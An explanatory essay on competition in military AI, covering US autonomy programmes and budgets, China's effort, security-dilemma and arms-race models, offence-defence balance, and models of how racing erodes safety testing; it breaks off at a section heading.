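# Competition in military AI: how it affects violence, and which institutions could reduce it

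## What military AI does and who competes to build it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human perception or judgement, such as recognising a tank in drone footage or working out which incoming missiles will land on a city. Some of it follows rules that engineers wrote, but most newer software uses machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from many examples. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel all build military AI and watch what their rivals build. Journalists and officials often call this an AI arms race. Strictly, an arms race is an unusually fast military build-up by two or more rivals in response to one another.

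In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow applications, such as image recognition, from frontier models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time and can plan and reason across many subjects. Pruet and colleagues think general systems may change relations between states more than narrow ones, though they add that the boundary between the two is blurring. OpenAI sells general systems, so it has a stake in that judgement. The weapons and targeting tools now in service rely a good deal on narrow AI.

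### Four uses

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most military drones do not meet this definition because a person steers them and decides when to strike. Autonomous weapons predate modern AI. In the 1980s, the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet ships and attack them without a person directing it. Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar.

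A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. The best-known American example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to identify people and objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran.

Threat-response systems detect a possible attack, classify it, and recommend or carry out a response. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would be a very large one. In the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), officials describe joining every sensor and interceptor in a single command-and-control system. (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" for the Department of Defense.)

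In cyber operations, the attack and defence of computer networks, AI can search code for flaws, write programs that exploit them, or detect intruders. A cyberattack can shut down a power grid, and a state that finds a rival inside its networks may be unable to tell whether the rival is spying or preparing to attack.

The categories overlap. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself is both a threat-response system and, by the definition above, an autonomous weapon.

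### Human in the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. If software marks a truck in a drone's video as a rocket launcher, no weapon fires until an operator looks at the picture and gives the order.

With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. The Phalanx gun on many warships works this way in its automatic mode. Its radar finds an incoming missile and the gun opens fire, but the crew can stop the gun from firing. Navies accept this because a missile skimming the sea may leave the crew only seconds to react.

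Neither label describes how much thought the person gives to the decision. An operator who approves a recommendation after a glance is as much in the loop as one who spends an hour checking it. US policy does not require a human in the loop for every weapon. The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without specifying what levels are appropriate.

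### Three levels of competition

Competition between states gets the most attention. The Senate Appropriations Committee justifies its spending plan in the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* by citing the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries", and names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, each side jams the radio link between the other's drones and their pilots, so drone makers add software that keeps the aircraft on its target after the link fails. Jamming therefore creates pressure to make weapons more autonomous, regardless of anyone's views on autonomy in principle.

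Inside each state, armed services and agencies compete for missions, money and skilled people. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. A new branch can argue for drones in budget disputes, and it also competes with the older branches.

American suppliers compete for contracts under the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme, which The Washington Times (2026) described as a push to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. Frontier AI companies compete to supply models for military analysis and planning.

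| Country | Main rivals | Services and agencies | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China, Russia | Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force; Special Operations Command; Defense Innovation Unit | Anduril, Palantir, SpaceX (with xAI), Google, OpenAI |
| China | United States | People's Liberation Army, including its Cyberspace Force | State-owned Norinco and AVIC; many younger private firms |
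| Russia | Ukraine, NATO members | Unmanned Systems Forces; military intelligence (GRU) | ZALA Aero, maker of the Lancet attack drone |
| Ukraine | Russia | Unmanned Systems Forces; Brave1, a state agency that funds defence start-ups | Many small drone makers, such as Vyriy and Skyeton |
| Israel | Iran, Hezbollah, Hamas | Israel Defense Forces, including the intelligence Unit 8200 | Elbit Systems, Rafael, Israel Aerospace Industries |

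Competition at each level intensifies competition at the others. A military service that wants money for drones can cite competition with China, and a company that wants to sell drones can cite both that competition and the service's demand for them.

### From Replicator to the Autonomous Warfare Command

In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, chiefly to offset China's advantage in numbers. It struggled to meet its targets. According to the trade site DroneXL (2026), Pentagon leaders moved it in late 2025 to Special Operations Command, which oversees US commando forces, and it became the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). A Pentagon official told the military news site Task & Purpose that the group was meant to unify the department's efforts to mass-produce uncrewed systems quickly.

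The US military has found it hard to unify its autonomous warfare efforts. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in May 2026 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, a headquarters subordinate to an existing command. In June a Senate committee proposed a larger command under a four-star general, modeled partly on Ukraine's drone branch. Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, reported that it was unclear how this would fit with the autonomous warfare group that Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America, had already set up.

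On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. A combatant command directs forces from all the services in one region or for one function. Hegseth also wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Services normally buy equipment and manage careers, so the command would take on part of their work. Hegseth argued that the lesson of Ukraine was that a system built to adapt quickly matters more than any one type of drone. In the same speech he named Elon Musk of SpaceX and Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril as co-directors of a separate project on the future of warfare, which puts two suppliers close to decisions about what the military will want.

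A team called Project Agincourt has a year to build the command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued a one-page memo on 30 November with a series of deadlines, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
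- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress on the command's powers over purchasing and its other service-like authorities.
- 7 January 2027: nominate the first permanent commander.
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin its basic work.

A new combatant command needs authorisation in law, but West and Strasiser wrote that the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component command. Rivalry between the services may therefore continue inside the new structure.

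### What the United States is spending

Most headline figures are budget requests. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Department of War requested $1,450 billion, including $350 billion it hoped to get through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority. The reconciliation request included $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", which the department broke down as follows.

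| Item | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| **Drone Dominance, total** | **53.6** |
| Purchases of uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy (machines that work together) | 4.5 |
| Personnel, training and upkeep | 4.3 |
| **Government-owned AI computing infrastructure** | **46.0** |
| **"AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified)** | **2.4** |
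| **AI "pace-setting projects", including support for cyber operations** | **0.5** |

Much of this is not strictly AI. The total includes drones flown by human pilots and interceptors that shoot drones down. The clearest AI item is the $46 billion for computing, which would serve the whole department, from maintenance to intelligence. The pace-setting projects come from the military AI strategy of January 2026.

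The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal 2027, about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had in fiscal 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the proposed increase appeared to be the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office.

Congress looks unlikely to provide this money. In April, Representative Ronny Jackson, a Republican, pointed out to Hegseth that most of DAWG's money depended on reconciliation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*. Democrats then won both houses in the November elections. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer possible. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reported that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on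 the Senate's defence appropriations panel, said on 23 November that Congress was "out of time" for one. The Autonomous Warfare Command has the same problem because its start-up money was to come from that bill, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

The ordinary budget bills contain much smaller sums. The House version has $1 billion for DAWG, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for a counter-drone task force. It spreads that money across the services, while Hegseth wants to concentrate the effort in one command. Congress had not agreed on either version by late November. Even the House figure is more than four times DAWG's 2026 budget, so American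 spending on autonomy is still rising fast, though far more slowly than requested.

Spending is also an unreliable measure of military strength. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process", meaning how well forces work the technology into their routines. Replicator's failure to meet its targets is consistent with that view.

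### China's effort

China publishes no equivalent of the American budget documents, so outsiders rely on procurement notices, company records and military parades. In 2021, Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is old, and it is not comparable to the $102.5 billion in the American request, which includes drones, interceptors and data centres.

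They also found that most of the Chinese military's AI equipment suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010, not state-owned arms makers. Before 2013, a few conglomerates dominated Chinese defence procurement. The shift follows a state policy called military-civil fusion, under which the armed forces draw on commercial technology. Companies therefore compete within China too, although the state has far more influence over them than Washington has over American firms.

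At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China's military displayed very large underwater drones, uncrewed combat aircraft and four-legged ground robots. The parade shows that the machines exist and that the leadership wants rivals to see them, but it is weak evidence about AI because spectators cannot tell how much the machines can do without an operator. Limited evidence also makes it hard to judge whether the term "arms race" fits, since it implies that each side responds to the other. American officials cite China when they ask for money, but it is much harder to establish from outside whether Chinese planners raise or lower their own spending in response.

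### Which outcomes matter

People with long experience in government disagree about whether this competition makes the world more or less violent. The national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could leave less time for decisions and make going to war politically easier. Others expect strong AI forces to deter attacks, or accurate weapons to spare civilians. A further question is whether other institutions, such as treaties, communication channels between rivals or jointly limited development, would lead to less violence.

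Competition in military AI could affect accidents, civilian deaths, the escalation of conflicts, and the start of wars that would otherwise not have happened. In an accident, a system does something its users did not intend, such as firing on a friendly aircraft. Civilian deaths include those from attacks that went as planned. Escalation is a rise in a conflict's intensity or scope, whether intended or not.

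These outcomes can move in opposite directions. If a targeting system halves the number of civilians who die in each strike, and commanders then order three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. A build-up that makes war less likely could make the wars that do occur worse. So anyone who claims that military AI "saves lives" or "causes wars" needs to specify which outcome they mean and what alternative they assume. For the institutions, the relevant alternative is an agreement that rivals would join and keep, which is harder to find than one that would work if they did.

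## Why rivals build up military AI even when both would prefer restraint

The governments of the United States and China might both prefer to spend less on military AI and still build more of it, because neither can be sure what the other is developing or what a later government there will want. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. No higher authority protects states, so each arms to protect itself. Its neighbours cannot be sure the weapons are only for defence, so they arm too.

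Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when this problem is severe and when it is mild. He noted that a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but in international politics "one state's gain in security often inadvertently threatens others". Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Whatever British ministers intended, that navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built a large fleet of its own, the British saw it as a threat.

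Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that if one side uses machines to make decisions faster, the other becomes less secure and automates to keep up. Both may end up with less control over their own forces and no lead. Scharre compares this with poison gas in the First World War. Fear of French research spurred Germany to develop gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered from it while neither side gained much.

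A state may sometimes be right to arm even when this makes a rival less secure, because a stronger force may deter a rival that wants to attack. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argued that arming can sometimes benefit a state even if its competitors will respond. The security dilemma is worst when neither side wants to attack and neither can prove it.

### Two games

Jervis compared two games in which two states each choose whether to arm or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. Higher numbers are better for the state that receives them.

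| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It arms alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both arm | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming whatever its rival does. It scores 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival arms. Two sensible governments therefore both arm and score 2 each, although both would have scored 3 by holding back. Trust does not help in a single round, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by arming.

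The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a rabbit. Applied to military AI, mutual restraint is each state's first choice, and the only reason to arm is fear that the other side will. If restraint is worth 4 to a state when its rival holds back and 1 when the rival arms, and arming is worth 3 and 2 in the same two cases, the better choice depends on the probability p that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good as arming when p is at least one half.

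That threshold depends on how bad it is to be the only one who held back. Jervis thought fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If holding back alone is worth −2 instead of 1, perhaps because the rival could then win a war with a single attack, a state needs to be 80% sure of the rival's restraint before restraint is its better choice. The belief that whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else raises the threshold by making it look worse to hold back alone.

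What it takes to sustain restraint depends on which game governments think they are in. In a stag hunt, reassurance can be enough, because both sides can hold back if each learns that the other would prefer restraint and expects it. In a prisoner's dilemma, something has to change the payoffs, and repetition can do this. Suppose the game goes on indefinitely and each side arms for good once it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first round (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every round after that (2 instead of 3). Restraint then pays for any state that values each round at least half as much as the one before. If the cheating stays hidden for two rounds, this threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71, so restraint is harder to sustain with weapons that are hard to observe.

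Governments can mistake an aggressive rival for an insecure one, or they can overlook the possibility of mutual restraint. British leaders made the first mistake in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as an insecure ruler with limited grievances, and Jervis writes that the resulting policy helped to destroy Europe. As an example of the second, he quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covers what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. It recommends that Britain build, without mentioning the possibility that neither country would.

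The games also treat each state as a single player. Jervis noted that cooperation is harder when a military-industrial complex values arms for their own sake, and the competing services and companies inside each country have reasons to value them that way. If we add 1.5 to every outcome in which a state arms, to represent contracts and jobs, the stag hunt in the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because arming alone is now worth 4.5 and mutual restraint is worth 4. Domestic interests could therefore put two countries in a prisoner's dilemma even if neither wants to exploit the other.

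### Richardson's model of an arms race

The games reduce arming to a single choice. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and meteorologist, described it as a process over time. Let x be one state's military spending and y the other's. Then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here dx/dt is the rate at which the first state's spending changes. It rises with the rival's spending, and k measures how strongly the state reacts. The state's own spending reduces it at a rate a, because arms use up money that people want for other things. The constant g stands for grievances or ambitions that would lead the state to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

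Spending settles when both rates of change are zero. For two identical states, this happens at x = y = g/(a − k). With a = 1 and g = 10, each state settles at 20 if k = 0.5 and at 100 if k = 0.9. At k = 1, spending never settles. Once the two states spend equally, the restraint from cost exactly cancels the reaction to the rival, and each state's spending grows by 10 per unit of time indefinitely. If k is above 1, spending grows at an increasing rate.

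Each state would spend 10 out of grievance alone. With k = 0.5, each then adds 5 in response to the other's 10, then 2.5 in response to that 5, and so on, until its total approaches 20. With k = 0.9, the additions are 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on, and each state's total approaches 100, five times as much, although neither state is any more hostile.

A spiral requires each state to react to the other. If the first state reacts with k = 0.9 and the second does not react, the second stays at 10 and the first settles at 19. An American build-up in response to China would therefore level off unless Chinese planners responded to it.

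Jervis thought Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914 well, when governments reacted sharply to one another's military budgets. The theory's main weakness is that it assumes states react mechanically, without foreseeing where the arms race will lead, whereas real governments can look ahead and negotiate. Researchers are also unlikely to be able to estimate k, the strength of a state's reaction to its rival's arms, for military AI. They would need years of spending figures from both sides, and China does not publish its figures.

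### Does software favour attack or defence?

Jervis used two variables to explain why some rivalries calm down and others spiral. The first is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. If defence is cheaper, each side can answer the other's new forces with a smaller addition of its own, so the build-up shrinks at each step and eventually stops. In Richardson's terms, k is below 1. The balance also matters in a crisis, because a frightened government is more likely to attack if striking first brings a large advantage.

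The second variable is whether other states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A line of forts, for example, is recognisably defensive because it cannot be used to invade. If states can tell the difference, one that only wants to keep what it has can show this by buying defensive forces, and it gets a warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive ones. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds.

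| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Most dangerous: even states that want only safety arm like aggressors | A security dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Aggression can succeed, but preparations for it give warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming others |

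He thought most of history came closest to the top right. Beliefs about the balance can matter as much as the balance itself. In 1914, trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, but most leaders expected the attacker to win quickly and planned accordingly.

In Ukraine, drones seem to help the defender. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that the front lines had become very static, partly because drones overhead spot any force that gathers for an assault. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson 2026) describes a strip some 20 miles wide in which a person may survive only minutes. But most of the drones Scharre had in mind still had human pilots, so the stalemate is better evidence about the effects of cheap flying cameras and explosives than about the effects of AI.

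Attackers benefit in other ways. Ukrainian drones hit oil facilities and other targets up to 1,000 miles away, according to Ferguson. Scharre pointed out that Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Jervis defined an advantage for offence in terms of the ability to destroy an army and take its territory, so drone boats, which take no territory, do not quite show one. But they make it cheap to hurt a country from a distance, which could alarm a government nearly as much as the prospect of invasion.

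The military balance may also shift. Scharre expects that swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another, could eventually attack from many directions at once and adjust as defenders react. Ferguson argues that huge drone forces run from data centres will favour major powers over smaller ones, contrary to what many people concluded from the Iran war. Cyber attackers already face some pressure to act early, because a tool that exploits a software flaw stops working when the target fixes the flaw.

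Software makes it hard to distinguish offence from defence, which is Jervis's second variable. A program that recognises tanks works equally well for the invader and the invaded. The Department of War wants its new government-owned computing to include regional centres alongside the combatant commands, and a Chinese analyst looking at overhead images of one could not tell whether it was being used to plan an attack, a defence or logistics. Scharre made a related point to Rodriguez, that governments can count aircraft and tanks but have no good way, short of fighting, to find out whose swarming algorithm is better.

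Military AI could also give rivals less warning. Jervis expected rivals to get warning when offensive and defensive forces look different, partly because new weapons usually take a long time to buy and are hard to hide. But a software update that lets thousands of existing drones choose their own targets could go out overnight.

Hardware still offers some clues about whether a state is preparing to defend itself or to attack. The Pentagon has requested money to extend protection against drones to more than 250 sites, and short-range interceptors around an airbase in Nebraska do not threaten China. But Jervis warned that defensive weapons can support an attack, as in 1973, when Egypt could not have attacked Israel without air defences that covered the battlefield.

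So military AI mostly belongs in the top row of the table, and the column depends on the use. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) expect smaller wars to speed up competition in military AI by showing what works. In their view, whether this makes war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the technology favours attack or defence, which they also leave open.

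### Is there an AI arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that "arms race" is the wrong term for competition in military AI. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by competition between them and not by domestic forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%.

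By this standard, military AI was nowhere near an arms race when Scharre wrote. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In the October 2025 interview he still put the share at roughly 1%. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and that most investment in it is unrelated to weapons. He prefers the term "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed forces that learn to use the technology best.

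The American defence budget request for fiscal 2027 weakens the argument from spending. Autonomy and AI account for 7% of the total, and the AI items without the drone programme for 3.4%. The trade site MeriTalk reported $58.5 billion, or 4%, for AI and joint command and control together. The categories differ from those in the 2020 estimate, but the share has clearly grown several times over. Bloomberg Government calculated that the whole request was 42% larger than the previous year's budget, far above Wallace's threshold.

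But without the reconciliation money, which Congress looks unlikely to provide, total growth would be below 10% even before inflation. Much of the drone money would also buy more of what already exists. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that Pentagon officials said the roughly $70 billion for drones and counter-drone systems was "all going into existing systems".

Wallace's definition also requires a second state that races for competitive reasons. China announced a 7.2% rise in its defence budget for 2025. Many outside analysts think it spends more than it reports, but nobody outside the government can say how much goes to AI. Rivalry with China only partly explains the American buildup. Hegseth drew on the war in Ukraine when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, and American drone makers would want the contracts whatever China did.

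Others think the race is obvious. Peter Quaranto (2026) writes in an essay for Notre Dame's Kroc Institute that the United States, China and other countries are "actively racing". He points to growing fleets of uncrewed vehicles and to the armed robot "wolves" that China showed at an exercise. He opposes the race and wants more diplomacy. Kempkey and colleagues call arms race dynamics "already observable" and describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share what they learn about weapons.

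The best case for the term "arms race" comes from Russia and Ukraine. Ukraine expects to make ten million drones in 2026, Ferguson reports, and its forces hit about 180,000 Russian targets in May, 12% more than in April. Manufacturers in direct contact with front-line units change their products within weeks, and Russia now mass-produces drones as well. Each side plainly responds to the other. For example, jamming has led to drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. But states at war always arm quickly, and arms race theories mostly try to explain why states do so in peacetime.

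Scharre does accept a looser meaning of "arms race". Biologists speak of arms races between predators and prey, in which each adapts to the other and neither gets ahead, and he thinks militaries could fall into an "arms race in speed" of this kind. The spending test could miss such a race, because software is cheap to copy and could change how forces fight while remaining 1% of the budget. An arms race in Wallace's sense between the United States and China is unproven, mainly because the evidence on China is missing. Scharre's alternative term, "security dilemma", fits better because it requires only that each side's efforts make the other less secure.

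### Race rhetoric and mistaken races

How people describe AI competition may affect what states do. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it makes cooperation look naive and can bring the race about. In the stag hunt, suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival will hold back. Restraint is worth 2.8 and arming 2.6, so it holds back. If speeches about a race lower that estimate to 40%, restraint is worth 2.2 and arming 2.4, so the government arms even though no one has built any new weapons.

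Governments often talk about AI as a race. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world", a view that CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) describes as common in the world's capitals. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) notes that the White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and used it to call for fewer barriers to innovation. Scharre worries that armed forces that believe they are in a race will cut corners on testing.

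Some of this language is meant to win arguments at home. According to CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, people usually declare an arms race to press for more spending, criticise whoever is in office or call for measures against a perceived danger. That makes it hard to say how much the rhetoric matters abroad. Chinese planners can read American budgets and watch American exercises, and they might respond to those in the same way even if every American speech were about peace. Warnings of a race can also be correct, and a government that played down a real build-up for fear of provoking a race would repeat the British mistake of the 1930s.

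Misperception can start a build-up even without rhetoric. Jervis describes a failure of empathy in which leaders know that their own weapons are defensive and assume that the other side knows it too, so they take any objection as proof of bad intentions. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear it, which implied that Soviet alarm would be evidence of aggressive plans.

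Sometimes one side races against a rival that is barely competing. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) argues that better intelligence about Nazi Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. The project took 0.4% of US economic output in 1944, and without it the Soviet Union would have needed longer to build its own bomb, because it would have had no American secrets to steal. That is easier to see in hindsight, since in 1942 the Americans could not rule out a German bomb and might have been defeated if they alone had held back. When the stakes are that high, it can be reasonable to race even if the opponent probably isn't racing.

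Better information can correct a mistaken belief that a rival is ahead. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a few. Satellite photographs can also show how many data centres and drone factories a rival has, but not what its software does.

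## How racing affects safety and testing

A state that fears falling behind in military AI can save time by testing less. How much safety it gives up depends on how close its rival is and how badly it wants to avoid losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of this tradeoff. The model describes teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but it can also apply to other races in which the first to finish gains a large advantage.

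### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability c, its skill at building the technology, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own technology works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

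Suppose both teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Overtaking is then worth almost s − D to the rival, because that is the chance that its own technology works. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore holds back if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can afford safety of at most D/e, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

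If the lead D is 0.2 and hostility e is 1, the leader can choose safety of at most 0.2 before the rival would gain by overtaking, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead but e = 0.25, the leader can choose 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%, so the higher hostility alone makes disaster four times as likely. When e = 0.25, the rival could overtake with safety just under 0.6, but letting the leader win is also worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 to it, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.9 instead, overtaking would be worth almost 0.7 to the rival and holding back only 0.675.

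### More teams and more information

To compare whole races, Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
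|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger in every case in the table. An exception occurs when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer model and finds a similar effect to the table's, in which splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

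The race is safest when teams have no information about capability, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead also cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. Letting teams know their rivals' capability (full information) rather than only their own (private information) can raise or lower the risk, depending on the race. In the table, full information is safer than private information when enmity is 0.5. But with two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, full information raises the risk from 33% to 42%, because a leading team that sees a rival close behind drops its precautions.

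### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter sets how reliably the higher score wins. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 98% of the time if it is 20. When luck plays no part, the leader's safety is again D/e. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only a little, so states take more precautions.

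When luck plays a large enough part in the race, rivals are also safer knowing each other's capabilities than keeping them secret. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close. In one example with high enmity, openness is safer as long as decisiveness is below about 6. Nobody knows this value for military AI, so it is unclear from the models whether more openness between Washington and Beijing would make either side more careful.

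Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed American leaders that they were behind in a close race. They hurried their own satellite programme, which failed in a December launch and succeeded in January. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and set off no such race. These cases show whether states sped up, but give little evidence of whether anyone skipped safety checks.

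In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's work is dangerous too, each side has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions protect it only partly. With full enmity and both sides contributing equally to the danger, this can halve the precautions each side takes. Military AI resembles this case, since two rivals will both field systems, and either system could malfunction in a crisis.

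*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which a state can deploy its best technology now, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. In the D/e formula the closest races are the most dangerous, but in this model the effect of a close race depends on the state that is behind. If that state is very hostile and its technology gives it a real chance of winning, it risks deploying a system it does not yet understand, and the danger falls once it catches up. A state that is less hostile or far behind holds back, and the danger rises as it catches up.

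They also found that safety research can make disasters more likely. Suppose an autonomous weapon has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and two rivals both consider that too risky to field. Research then cuts the risk to 10% and both field the weapon, so the chance of at least one disaster rises from zero to 19%. Once both would field the weapon anyway, further safety improvements make everyone safer.

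There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. Each round, safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

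In an exploratory analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that being ahead makes players more careful. That effect was significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and only if both players had chosen safe development in the round before. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a military accident can kill other people.

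### Why weapons may be different

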